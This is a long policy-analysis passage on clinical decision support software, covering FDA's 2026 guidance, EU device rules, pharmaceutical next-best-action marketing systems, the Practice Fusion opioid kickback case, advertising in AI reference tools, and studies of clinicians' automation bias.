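- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
- the relevant facts about the particular patient, and any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

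Developers can use another approach if it also allows independent review. FDA asks them to start with the information that matters most to the decision and to avoid overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA now expects less detail than in 2022, which helps companies that want to keep their methods secret.

FDA's examples are stricter than this might suggest. A ranked list of cancer drugs can pass if the software provides the full reports of the studies it used, identifies those that best match the patient, explains the ranking and shows the warnings from the labelling. A ranked list of depression treatments fails because the software omits the full reports and doesn't identify the closest studies. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It still fails, partly because the doctor can't tell which facts about the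 patient most influenced the suggestions.

### The antibiotic example

FDA's examples of the single-option exception include software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. In the table, one feature changes at a time, and the software is assumed to meet every criterion the change does not affect.

| What the software does | Result | FDA text or inference |
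|---|---|---|
| Lists several suitable antibiotics for a doctor | Not a device | Inference from FDA's examples of other treatment lists, including order options for pneumonia |
| Recommends one antibiotic to a doctor | Device, but FDA does not enforce if it is the only clinically appropriate option | FDA text |
| Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Device, fails the first criterion | FDA text |
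| Recommends an antibiotic for a patient who may die without prompt treatment | Device, fails the fourth criterion | Inference from FDA's general rule and its examples of sepsis alarms and emergency back pain |
| Recommends an antibiotic to the patient | Device, fails the third criterion | FDA's general rule on advice to patients; applying it to antibiotics is inference |

Doctors can treat many infections with more than one antibiotic. If two drugs would be appropriate and the software shows only one, the exception does not apply. But the doctor would see the same screen if only one drug were appropriate, so they may not know that the developer ruled out a reasonable alternative. The exception seems safest when the software also shows the reason the other drugs are unsuitable, such as an allergy or a resistant infection.

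Spectroscopy measures how a sample interacts with light, which can help identify bacteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the town hall slides by Faruq and Deoras (2026), marks this version as failing the first criterion because the software is now interpreting a signal. If the laboratory had already identified the bacterium and recorded its name, the software could probably read the name and stay within the exception, judging by FDA's treatment of laboratory results. The doctor might see the same recommendation in both cases, but in the second, a different instrument or person has identified the bacterium, which is the part FDA wants to oversee.

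In the emergency, replacing the single drug with a list would probably not help, because the lack of time is a problem under the fourth criterion and a list only solves a problem under the third. For advice to a patient, showing that only one drug was suitable would not help, because the third criterion also requires the user to be a health care professional. FDA's closest example is an app that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. It fails the third criterion because the user is a patient and the fourth because the decision is urgent. Some low-risk products may benefit from FDA's other policies for software that patients use.

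### Does review prevent reliance?

The exemption rests on an argument that the statute states only briefly:

1. The clinician can see the basis for the recommendation.
2. The clinician understands it.
3. The clinician has time to review it.
4. Therefore the clinician does not rely mainly on the software.

The argument works fairly well for software that applies a published guideline. In one FDA example, a program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, names the guideline, shows how the patient matches its criteria and indicates whether any expected data were missing. A kidney specialist could follow the same steps by hand and get the same list.

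The fourth criterion is harder to apply to language models. When somebody at the town hall asked how it applies to them, Deoras answered that software using a language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. He did not explain what would be sufficient.

A language model can give reasons for its recommendation, but those reasons are also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. Suppose a model recommends an antibiotic and cites a guideline, but a medically irrelevant phrase in the notes led it to pick that drug. The doctor could read the guideline, find that it supports the drug, and still not know that the phrase had affected the recommendation.

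One reply is that the recommendation is justified if the guideline is real and fits the patient, however the model arrived at it. A doctor can judge a colleague's suggestion on its merits without knowing how the colleague reached it. This seems right for the case at hand, and it is a good argument for designs in which the model retrieves a guideline and shows the relevant passage next to the patient's data.

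A model's explanation is less useful to the doctor when the problem is something the model left out. If the model ignored the patient's poor kidney function, its explanation may not mention kidneys, and the doctor has to notice the gap unaided. The doctor also can't infer from good reasons in one case how the model will behave in the next. FDA recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, which is straightforward for a program that follows guidelines, but there may be no reliable way to do this for a language model.

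FDA wants clinicians to be able to assess whether the data behind the software represent their own patients. A developer who builds on another company's general-purpose model may not know all the data that model was trained on. The 2026 text allows the developer to describe the general approach as "AI/ML techniques", but a doctor learns very little from that phrase about when to distrust the software. Clinical studies of the finished product would help more if they tested the specific task and the kinds of patient the doctor sees. They would give the doctor a reason to trust the software in general, but not a way to check a particular recommendation.

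When FDA judges whether a clinician has time to review a recommendation, it considers how urgent the decision is but largely leaves out how busy the clinician is. A doctor rushing through a long queue of routine renewals faces no emergency but still has no time to review them. Language models could make this worse because they can produce a page of plausible justification in seconds, which a doctor may need ten minutes to check against the record.

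**Relying on one's own judgment.** Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. They establish only that the clinician could review the recommendation, and the clinician may still click "accept" without doing so. Experiments on over-reliance test how often this happens. The law partly avoids the problem because the fourth criterion depends on intent. Software can meet it if the maker intends clinicians to review the basis for a recommendation and gives them what they need to do so, even if most never do.

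The software can also fail to flag a problem, which leaves the clinician with no recommendation or supporting basis to review. Telling the clinician about missing data helps in some of these cases, but not when the software had the data and did not identify it as important.

### Lists, single answers and over-reliance

Critics of the 2022 rules argued that developers had to make their software worse to keep it exempt from device regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that developers seemed to need a list of options for every situation, even where good practice pointed to one. Frier Levitt, another law firm, similarly reports the criticism that a developer who knew a patient should have one particular drug would have had to add others to avoid regulation. Critics, including the current chair of the Senate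 health committee, also argued that FDA had imposed conditions that Congress never wrote.

Padding the list with weaker options is not much of a safeguard either. FDA has always allowed developers to rank the options, so a hurried doctor could take the top one every time. The weaker options would then give doctors more to read without making them think harder about the choice, and occasionally a doctor might choose one.

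Critics of the 2026 rules argue that they invite more reliance on the software while removing a reason for FDA to examine it. *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), a commentary on KevinMD, a website for doctors, warns that recommendations will seem more objective than their evidence warrants. The doctor remains liable, it says, but "influence is harder to regulate than responsibility". It also warns that commercial pressure will encourage developers to interpret "clinically appropriate" generously. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, still see a risk to patients from scores and diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. Goodman and Morgan argue in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026) that the looser rules make such research more necessary.

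Both criticisms can be right. Requiring a list was a poor way to make doctors think, and the exception that replaced it places more weight on the fourth criterion, the hardest one for language models to meet. Developers must still meet that criterion to qualify for the exception, but if FDA doesn't review the software before sale, it may not learn that a developer misjudged this until clinicians are already using the software.

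In its guidance, FDA moved the discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion, where it still defines the term and considers both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision. Cooley reports this move, as do Gonzalez and Newberger. But the law firm alert Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) lists the discussion as removed, and Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) also describes automation and time pressure as factors that FDA has taken out.

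FDA kept the rule that treats single answers as directives but removed the main reason for it, the claim that a single answer makes automation bias more likely than a list does. Cooley objects that FDA's evidence on automation bias was thin anyway, because FDA cites only one article, from a 2004 aerospace conference. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but there is other research on automation bias.

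### The European rule

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Software that only stores or transmits records, or does a simple search, is generally not a medical device. But software that processes a patient's data for a medical purpose usually is, and Rule 11 of the regulation determines its risk class.

Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, the second lowest of the main classes. It is in class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent certification body must assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale.

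The EU's guidance on the rule, which a group of national regulators revised in 2025, distinguishes between software that informs a decision and software that drives it. This distinction helps to set the software's class but does not exempt it from regulation. The guidance lists software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor as an example of class IIa, while FDA treats a very similar product as exempt if the doctor can review the basis for the ranking. The list of antibiotics would presumably also be at least class IIa in Europe, and the version for emergencies could be higher.

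In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the Medical Device Regulation that would rewrite Rule 11 and put some software in a lower risk class. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law. The EU AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk AI, so a European developer may have to plan for a clinician's review even where the device rules do not depend on it.

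## AI suggestions in drug marketing

Drug companies also use software to decide which clinicians to contact and what to tell them. This software, which the industry calls *next best action*, ranks what staff should do next with a given clinician. The device rules do not apply to it. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *'Next-Best-Action' for Data Analytics* (2022) described such systems as increasingly mainstream among sales and marketing teams, and among medical science liaisons, who answer doctors' scientific questions about a drug.

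A drug company can also reach doctors through the software they use to treat patients. This has already led to a criminal case.

### How the system chooses

Older systems often followed fixed rules or decision trees, according to IQVIA's *Next best success factors for deploying a next best suggestion program*. A rule might be to visit any doctor whose prescriptions have fallen for two months in a row. Newer products from IQVIA, which sells data and software to drug companies, learn from data instead. The system described in IQVIA's *The Future of Next Best Action* (2024) picks the doctor, the channel (such as a visit, call or email) and the message.

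*Personalization as a Game* (Mishra, 2026), written by an employee of the drug company Roche, describes one design in unusual detail. The design uses prescription records, insurance claims, the company's log of its contacts with each doctor, and digital traces such as clicks. Prescription data sold for marketing normally leave out patients' names but include the doctor's.

The software then predicts how each doctor would respond to each action the company could take. *Personalized next-best action recommendation with multi-party interaction learning for automated decision-making* (2021) describes the general method, which is to predict the reward from every candidate action, given the customer's current situation, and recommend the actions with the highest predicted rewards. The company defines the reward, which could be an opened email, a meeting or a new prescription.

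Mishra adds a model of the doctor's character, in which each doctor is one of several types. Doctors of different types differ in how much weight they give to trial evidence, colleagues' opinions, patients' outcomes and insurance coverage, and in how reluctant they are to change habits. The company can't observe a doctor's type, so it starts with a probability for each type and revises these probabilities after every response.

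In Mishra's example, a company is launching a cancer drug and considers three types, with starting probabilities of 35%, 45% and 20%. A webinar by a prominent specialist has the highest expected payoff for the company, at 0.605, compared with 0.555 for a detailed clinical presentation. The company therefore offers the webinar, and the doctor replies that she needs more data. The model puts the chance of that reply at 65% for the evidence-driven type, 20% for the next and 40% for the last. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is evidence-driven is now:

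(0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.2275 ÷ 0.3975 ≈ 57%

The clinical presentation now has the highest payoff, at 0.666, so the system switches to it. When she starts using the drug for some patients, the probability rises to 78%, and the company tailors everything it sends her to suit an evidence-driven doctor.

**Constraints.** A representative can make only a few visits a day, some doctors refuse them, and the company may send only messages that its reviewers have approved. A cautious design removes forbidden actions before it scores the rest. Mishra instead includes regulation in the company's payoff, which is roughly:

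revenue − cost + the doctor's long-term value − regulatory risk + information gained about the doctor

Each of the last three terms has an adjustable weight, so enough expected revenue can outweigh regulatory risk. Patients' outcomes appear only in the model of what the doctor wants, not in the company's payoff.

The representative sees a short ranked list of suggestions, such as "Visit Dr Brown this week and discuss the 12-week results", and accepts or dismisses each one. Aktana's *Personalize every HCP engagement*, a vendor's product page, advertises that district managers can see how individual representatives respond. This may help managers find bad suggestions, but it may also lead representatives to accept suggestions to avoid explaining why they dismissed them.

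Developers retrain the model on the system's records of what the representative did and what the doctor prescribed afterwards, but these records are skewed. If the system never suggests visiting a certain kind of doctor, the records will contain little information about whether such visits work. And if representatives dismiss suggestions to visit doctors they know they can't persuade, the suggestions they accept will look more effective than the full list would have been.

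### Who will prescribe, and whom a visit would change

A *response model* predicts which doctors will prescribe. An *uplift model*, or effect model, estimates how much a doctor's chance of prescribing would change if they were contacted. *Uplift Regression* (2019) traces uplift models to work published between 1999 and 2002, and notes that campaigns using response models concentrate on the people most likely to respond.

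Suppose a representative has time for one visit this week. All the figures are invented.

| Doctor | Chance of a new prescription after a visit | Chance without a visit | Effect of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 80% | 78% | +2 points |
| Brown | 40% | 20% | +20 points |
| Chen | 55% | 60% | −5 points |

A response model ranks them Adams, Chen, Brown. An uplift model ranks them Brown, Adams, Chen, and recommends not visiting Chen. *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (2018) describes both mistakes in the response model's ranking. Some customers, like Adams, would have bought anyway, so contacting them wastes money. Others, like Chen, would have bought if the campaign had not annoyed them.

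A response model also makes a sales team appear more effective than it is. The representative visits Adams, Adams prescribes the drug, and the system records the visit as a success, even though Adams would almost certainly have prescribed it anyway.

Nobody can fill in both columns for a single doctor, since Brown either gets a visit or doesn't. *Learning to rank for uplift modeling* (2020) calls this the main challenge of the method. It defines uplift as the difference in response rates between people who received the contact and people who did not, assuming the contact was assigned at random. The company could visit a random 100 of 200 doctors who resemble Brown. If 40 of the visited doctors and 20 of the others prescribe, the estimated effect is 20 points, although with groups this small the true effect could easily be anywhere from about 8 to 32 points. For doctors like Adams, the same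 test would have a margin of error of about 11 points, too large to detect an effect of 2 points.

Because of this noise, a model that predicts responses sometimes chooses whom to contact better than one that estimates the effect of contact. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) reports that this can happen when effects are small and the people likely to respond are also the people whose behavior contact would change. A response model can do badly when some people, like Chen, react negatively to contact.

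The ranking changes again if the company considers the size of each sale, as *Response Transformation and Profit Decomposition for Revenue Uplift Modeling* (2019) proposes. If Adams would put 15 patients on the drug and Brown only one, a visit adds an average of 0.3 patients for Adams and 0.2 for Brown.

None of these calculations measures benefit to patients. Brown might not have heard about a useful drug, or might have had good reasons to doubt it.

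The published claims about effectiveness are weaker than they sound. Mishra claims a 34% improvement in predicting engagement and a 28% rise in content relevance, based on synthetic data and a pilot with real clinicians. Better predictions of engagement do not show that the suggestions changed prescribing, and a vendor that reports higher sales among recommended doctors may only have found more doctors like Adams. A convincing test would withhold the suggestions from a random group of representatives and have someone outside the company compare the results.

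### Dashboards, suggestions and agents

At the company, *decision support* is a dashboard showing that Brown's prescriptions fell by a third in June. The representative decides whether that calls for a visit. Aktana sells software that detects such changes. IQVIA (2025) offers an assistant that answers staff's questions in plain language, but it also advertises "actionable recommendations", so one conversation could move from support to augmentation.

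A suggested call is *decision augmentation*, because nothing happens until the representative acts on it.

In *decision automation*, the software sends Brown an email by itself, or an AI agent writes to her, answers her reply and books a visit. IntuitionLabs' *A Guide to Next Best Action (NBA) in Pharma Marketing* (2025), another vendor's page, lists AI agents among its updates for 2026.

These degrees apply to the company's decision to contact a doctor. Brown still decides what to prescribe, even if nobody at the company knows that an agent has been writing to her. But automation removes a representative who might have noticed that her clinic treats only children, or that her question was about an unapproved use. Companies normally pass such questions to their medical staff, and an agent would have to recognise them and pass them on too.

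### Approved messages and unapproved uses

Most of the legal limits concern what the company says and pays for. It may not promote a drug for off-label uses, though FDA lets companies share scientific publications about unapproved uses with clinicians under certain conditions. The requirement to balance benefits and risks also covers a screen display or a text message, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance for Regulatory Considerations for Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*.

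The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully pay someone, or accept payment, for ordering or recommending a product that a federal health program may pay for. The main American industry code, a voluntary one from the trade group PhRMA, rules out entertainment and most gifts. It also calls on companies to respect the wishes of doctors who don't want sales representatives to see their prescribing data. A company following the code should presumably also stop its software from using those doctors' data to suggest visits to representatives.

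A system can follow every rule about messages and still direct the messages to doctors who prescribe off-label. Suppose a company sells a blood-pressure tablet that, like Baxfendy, is approved only for use with other blood-pressure drugs. The company rewards its system for each new prescription in the 60 days after a contact.

A visit to a doctor who follows the labelling adds one new prescription on average, because few of that doctor's patients qualify. A visit to a doctor who gives the tablet alone to newly diagnosed patients adds four, because many more patients are candidates. The system will learn to rank the second group higher, although nobody set it up to look for off-label prescribing and its data has no field for it. Every email these doctors receive states the approved use correctly.

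The company could argue that it sent truthful information to doctors who treat high blood pressure. A prosecutor could reply that the company intended the off-label sales if its managers knew where those sales came from and left the reward unchanged. Whether the company intended them probably depends on what the managers saw.

The obvious remedy is to reward only prescriptions that fit the labelling, but this is difficult because the diagnosis on the insurance claim is high blood pressure in both groups. The company would have to check whether each patient was also taking another blood-pressure drug. A less scrupulous company could use the same data to seek out off-label prescribers. It also makes sense for compliance staff to inspect the top of the ranking regularly, as well as the messages.

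Outsiders are unlikely to notice the problem. FDA could watch the AstraZeneca commercial it objected to, which featured teenagers. But while a company sends FDA its promotional materials, it does not send the ranked list of doctors who will receive them.

### Reviewing messages that software writes

Language models make the reviewers' job harder. In Mishra's design, a language model writes content to suit the doctor's inferred type. If a company sent each of 5,000 doctors a different message every month, and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each message, the review would take about 830 hours each month, or the full working time of five people.

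Alternatively, the company can approve individual pieces of content and let the software combine them, but the combined message can still mislead. An email might open with the fall in blood pressure and leave the potassium risk to the last line, where few doctors will read it. The company can reduce this danger by locking each benefit statement to its matching risk statement and having reviewers read a random sample of finished messages.

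Software can also take over part of the review. It might highlight claims that lack a reference, which is support, or recommend that the reviewer approve or reject a message, which is augmentation. If it releases messages that pass its checks, nobody reviews them beforehand, even if the company's procedure requires sign-off. If similar models write and check the text, both may miss the same misleading implication.

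### What an opioid maker bought from Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion sold a much more direct form of influence. The San Francisco company gave doctors free, advertising-supported software for patient records, and about 30,000 practices used it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). Drug companies also paid it to create clinical decision support alerts, which appeared while a doctor was dealing with a patient.

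The fullest account is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), whose contents Practice Fusion admitted. It calls the client "Pharma Co. X", but federal charges against Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, identify Purdue as the payer.

The two companies began talking in 2013. One early idea was to help doctors check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. The companies dropped it in favour of an alert that would increase sales of extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours and are highly addictive. By 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses because of public concern about opioids, and Practice Fusion offered its software as a way to counteract the decline. Its sales presentation covered patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which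 were less dangerous but less profitable for the client.

Practice Fusion calculated that the client would earn back 5.8 to 7.8 times its spending. A revised model predicted 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the calculation out of the written proposal and explain it in person. The proposal included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

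In the contract, which took effect in March 2016, the client agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. Under its terms, the project was to follow national guidelines and not encourage use of the client's products. The client's marketing department paid for the project and helped design it.

The client's director of electronic marketing proposed a box for doctors to tick when they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt them to reassess treatment later. Practice Fusion then added these drugs to the treatment options. Its chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain or prescribing these opioids, approved the change.

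That same March, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It recommended other treatments over opioids and, when doctors did start opioids, immediate-release ones at the lowest effective dose. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but left out its recommendations. They took most of the treatment list from a medical journal article on opioid abuse, added opioids, and ignored the article's advice on screening patients for addiction.

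The finished alert went live in July 2016 and had three stages:

1. It encouraged the doctor to record a pain score.
2. If the patient had scored at least four out of ten twice within three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. If the patient had scored at least four twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, it told the doctor to create a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments.

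The menu listed nine options in alphabetical order, from additional drugs (such as antispasmodics) to surgery. "Opioid therapy", with extended-release drugs in brackets, was sixth. The menu appeared even for patients whose pain was not severe, and for patients who had come in twice with unrelated short-term pain. It did not indicate that some options were much riskier than others.

A few thresholds triggered the alert, so the design did not require AI. It presented an unranked menu and did not recommend a particular drug. That is close to decision support by the definitions used here, and it looks less forceful than the single answers that FDA has worried about. The client's influence came from other decisions, which affected which patients triggered the alert, how much attention the doctor paid to pain, and whether a risky drug appeared as an equal alongside physical therapy. Doctors could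 not tell from the menu alone who had paid for it or which guideline was missing.

In December 2016 Practice Fusion told the client that the alert had appeared during 21 million visits and that prescribing was shifting towards extended-release opioids. Its own data showed that patients on these drugs were the least likely to report less pain, with only 39% doing so. A lawyer for the client said the program had not had a proper legal review and considered pausing it, but it continued. The materials Practice Fusion supplied for the belated review did not explain the program's commercial purpose.

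The alert appeared about 230 million times before it ended in spring 2019. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. This comparison alone is weak evidence that the alert caused the difference, because doctors with many patients in pain would both see more alerts and prescribe more opioids. But Practice Fusion accepted the Department's statement that the alert had led to additional prescriptions.

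Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. This included a criminal fine of $25.4 million and forfeiture of nearly $1 million. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, which also covered 13 other sponsored alerts and allegations that the company had misrepresented its software to obtain official certification. The company admitted the opioid scheme, but the other civil claims remained allegations.

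Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with two felonies, taking kickbacks and conspiring to take them, in the first criminal case against a vendor of health records software. They deferred the prosecution on several conditions, including that the company publish documents about its conduct and hire an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The Department of Justice recorded in the agreement that the company received no credit for voluntary disclosure, because it had not identified the scheme even after prosecutors demanded documents about the client.

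### Advertising in AI reference tools

OpenEvidence is a newer free service for doctors that is also funded mainly by advertising. A doctor types a question, and a language model answers it with citations from medical journals and guidelines. The company says 65% of American doctors use it. It received more than 42 million questions in September 2026, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

A study in *JAMA* gives a better picture of how OpenEvidence is used, although the company supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that the study covered 271 million queries, and that monthly users rose from 355 clinicians in January 2024 to about 703,000 in June 2026. A third of physicians' queries were about treatment and management. Many were outside the doctor's own specialty. About 70% of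 surgeons' queries, for example, were about non-surgical topics. Doctors are presumably less able to spot a slanted answer in a field they know less well.

Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, drawing on the Financial Times, puts expected advertising revenue for 2026 at $400 million to $500 million. The advertisers are often drug and device companies, according to an account of an NBC News report that SoylentNews reposted in May 2026. In the same account, most of the doctors NBC asked said they opened the cited sources only when an answer surprised them.

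An advertisement beside an answer differs from what Practice Fusion sold. Its client helped decide the clinical content, and doctors had no reason to think that content was advertising. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a critical commentary in an Italian newspaper, accepts that nobody claims advertisers choose the treatments, but raises the concern that a tool's source of income sooner or later affects its priorities.

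This concern is worth taking seriously even without assuming misconduct. A doctor's question reveals which decision the doctor is making at that moment, whereas a next best action system has to infer this from old prescriptions. An advertisement for a fourth blood-pressure drug could therefore appear just as a doctor asks what to add after three have failed. The company also has a commercial reason to keep its largest advertisers satisfied, and a small change in which studies the software retrieves could favour one of them even if every sentence in the answer were true.

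Accuracy tests would probably miss such a change, since two drugs can both be correct answers to a question. Exame describes a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which three general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence, and a later letter in the journal that questioned how far the results apply. A hospital cannot learn from either whether advertising affects the answers. A more useful test would be to ask the same questions before, during and after an advertising campaign, and count how often the sponsor's drug comes first.

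Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, announced in March 2026 that it would add OpenEvidence to its patient records system for doctors, nurses and pharmacists to use. A hospital that does this could ask for a version without advertisements, or at least for a record of the advertisements its staff saw beside each question.

### FDA's policy on drug-company software

On 20 October 2026, FDA (2026) released final guidance on software that a drug company, or someone acting on its behalf, distributes for use with its prescription drugs. The guidance applies if what the user sees "supplements, explains, or is otherwise textually related to" one of the company's drugs. FDA treats that output as labelling, whether the user is a patient, a caregiver or a clinician (The Legal 500, *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-related Software*, 2026).

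If the software is essential to using the drug safely and effectively, or good studies show that it meaningfully improves a clinical outcome, its output generally becomes part of the labelling that FDA must approve. Otherwise the output is promotional labelling, and the company sends it to FDA on the usual advertising form when users first receive it. Output from most apps that work without a connected device will be promotional, according to Pollard, Mikson and colleagues (2026) in *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*.

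Companies have a reason not to study their own software. Good evidence would let them describe the app's benefit in the official labelling, but FDA would then have to approve some later changes to the app's content. A company that keeps the app as promotional material can update it faster, and must submit an update only if it changes what users see. That rule is easy to follow when the app's screens are fixed, but harder when a language model may write something new for every user.

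Whether the guidance covers a piece of software depends heavily on who distributes it. Software from a developer working under an agreement with a drug company can be covered. Software from a developer with no such link falls outside the guidance, even if the developer expects people to use it with a particular drug, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-Related Software* (2026). So a drug company's own chatbot about its blood-pressure tablet would be covered. The answers from an independent reference tool probably would not, even if the same company were its largest advertiser, although the advertisements themselves must still follow the promotion rules. The device exemption doesn't fill this gap, because none of its four criteria concerns who pays for the software.

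Practice Fusion's alert would be a difficult case under this policy. It resulted from an agreement with a drug company, but it named only a class of drugs, not a brand. Pollard and colleagues note that FDA has left the meaning of "otherwise textually related" open, so it is unclear whether the alert would have counted as labelling. The Anti-Kickback Statute would apply either way, but prosecutors would first have to find out about the payment.

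## How clinicians respond to AI suggestions

Practice Fusion's alert, like honest advice, could change a patient's treatment only if a doctor acted on it. Researchers have studied how clinicians respond to software advice in experiments with planted errors, trials of working products and routine care. Most of this work concerns diagnosis, because a diagnosis is easier to mark right or wrong than a prescription.

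It helps to know what clinicians thought before they saw the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded this for 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw an answer from a language model (Llama-4 Scout) with the sources it had retrieved, judged whether each source supported the model's answer, and could then change their own.

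Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. In the 171 cases where the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, physicians switched to the model's answer 64% of the time. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time.

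The same physicians sometimes followed bad advice and sometimes ignored good advice, and the average doesn't show either. The average may also slightly overstate the software's benefit, because no group answered the questions twice without the software, and a second look alone might have corrected some mistakes.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a well-known experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system that did not exist. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

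| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not readings with and without suggestions, so the gap between the columns does not measure the harm done by AI. It is unclear how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures cannot be applied directly to practice because the system was simulated. A clinic would also probably soon stop using a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms.

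In *Automation bias in action*, published in July 2026, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers went through 60 mammogram cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% alone and 39% with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. With AI, they also looked at those images slightly less intently.

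False alarms had no such effect. On 14 cancer-free cases where the AI marked something, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. These experienced readers could dismiss a wrong mark, but they seem to have searched less carefully where there was no mark, which is also automation bias. The study had only ten readers and used deliberately difficult cases, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary screening.

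False alarms seem to mislead inexperienced readers more than experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Together with the screening study, this suggests that experience protects people better against false alarms than against abnormalities the AI fails to flag.

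*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how AI advice and time pressure affected medical experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These harmful switches were about as common with time pressure as without it (roughly 7% of assessments), but the estimates ended up further from the truth under time pressure. FDA assumes that urgency increases automation bias, and in this experiment it seems to have made the errors larger rather than more frequent.

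On this threshold, the AI did slightly more harm than good. The result was very different in a trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted a harmful wrong suggestion in 12. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so it misled pathologists in a tenth of the cases where it could have. The AI's accuracy probably protected patients more than the pathologists' scepticism did.

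Language models give fluent reasons for their suggestions, and doctors can usually choose whether to consult them. In a trial first released in 2025 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training and choice are enough to protect doctors from a model's errors. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. One group received error-free answers, and the other received answers to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors.

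NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and that the group that received errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, by about 14 percentage points. A 20-hour course did not prevent the lower scores, although it is more training than most doctors are likely to get before they start using such a tool.

### Whether explanations help

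Showing doctors where AI advice comes from should help them reject wrong advice, if they follow it because they can't see its source. Doctors also ask for this. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians' scepticism about language models often came from the lack of visible evidence behind a diagnosis. But making doctors more willing to accept advice is a different goal from helping them reject bad advice.

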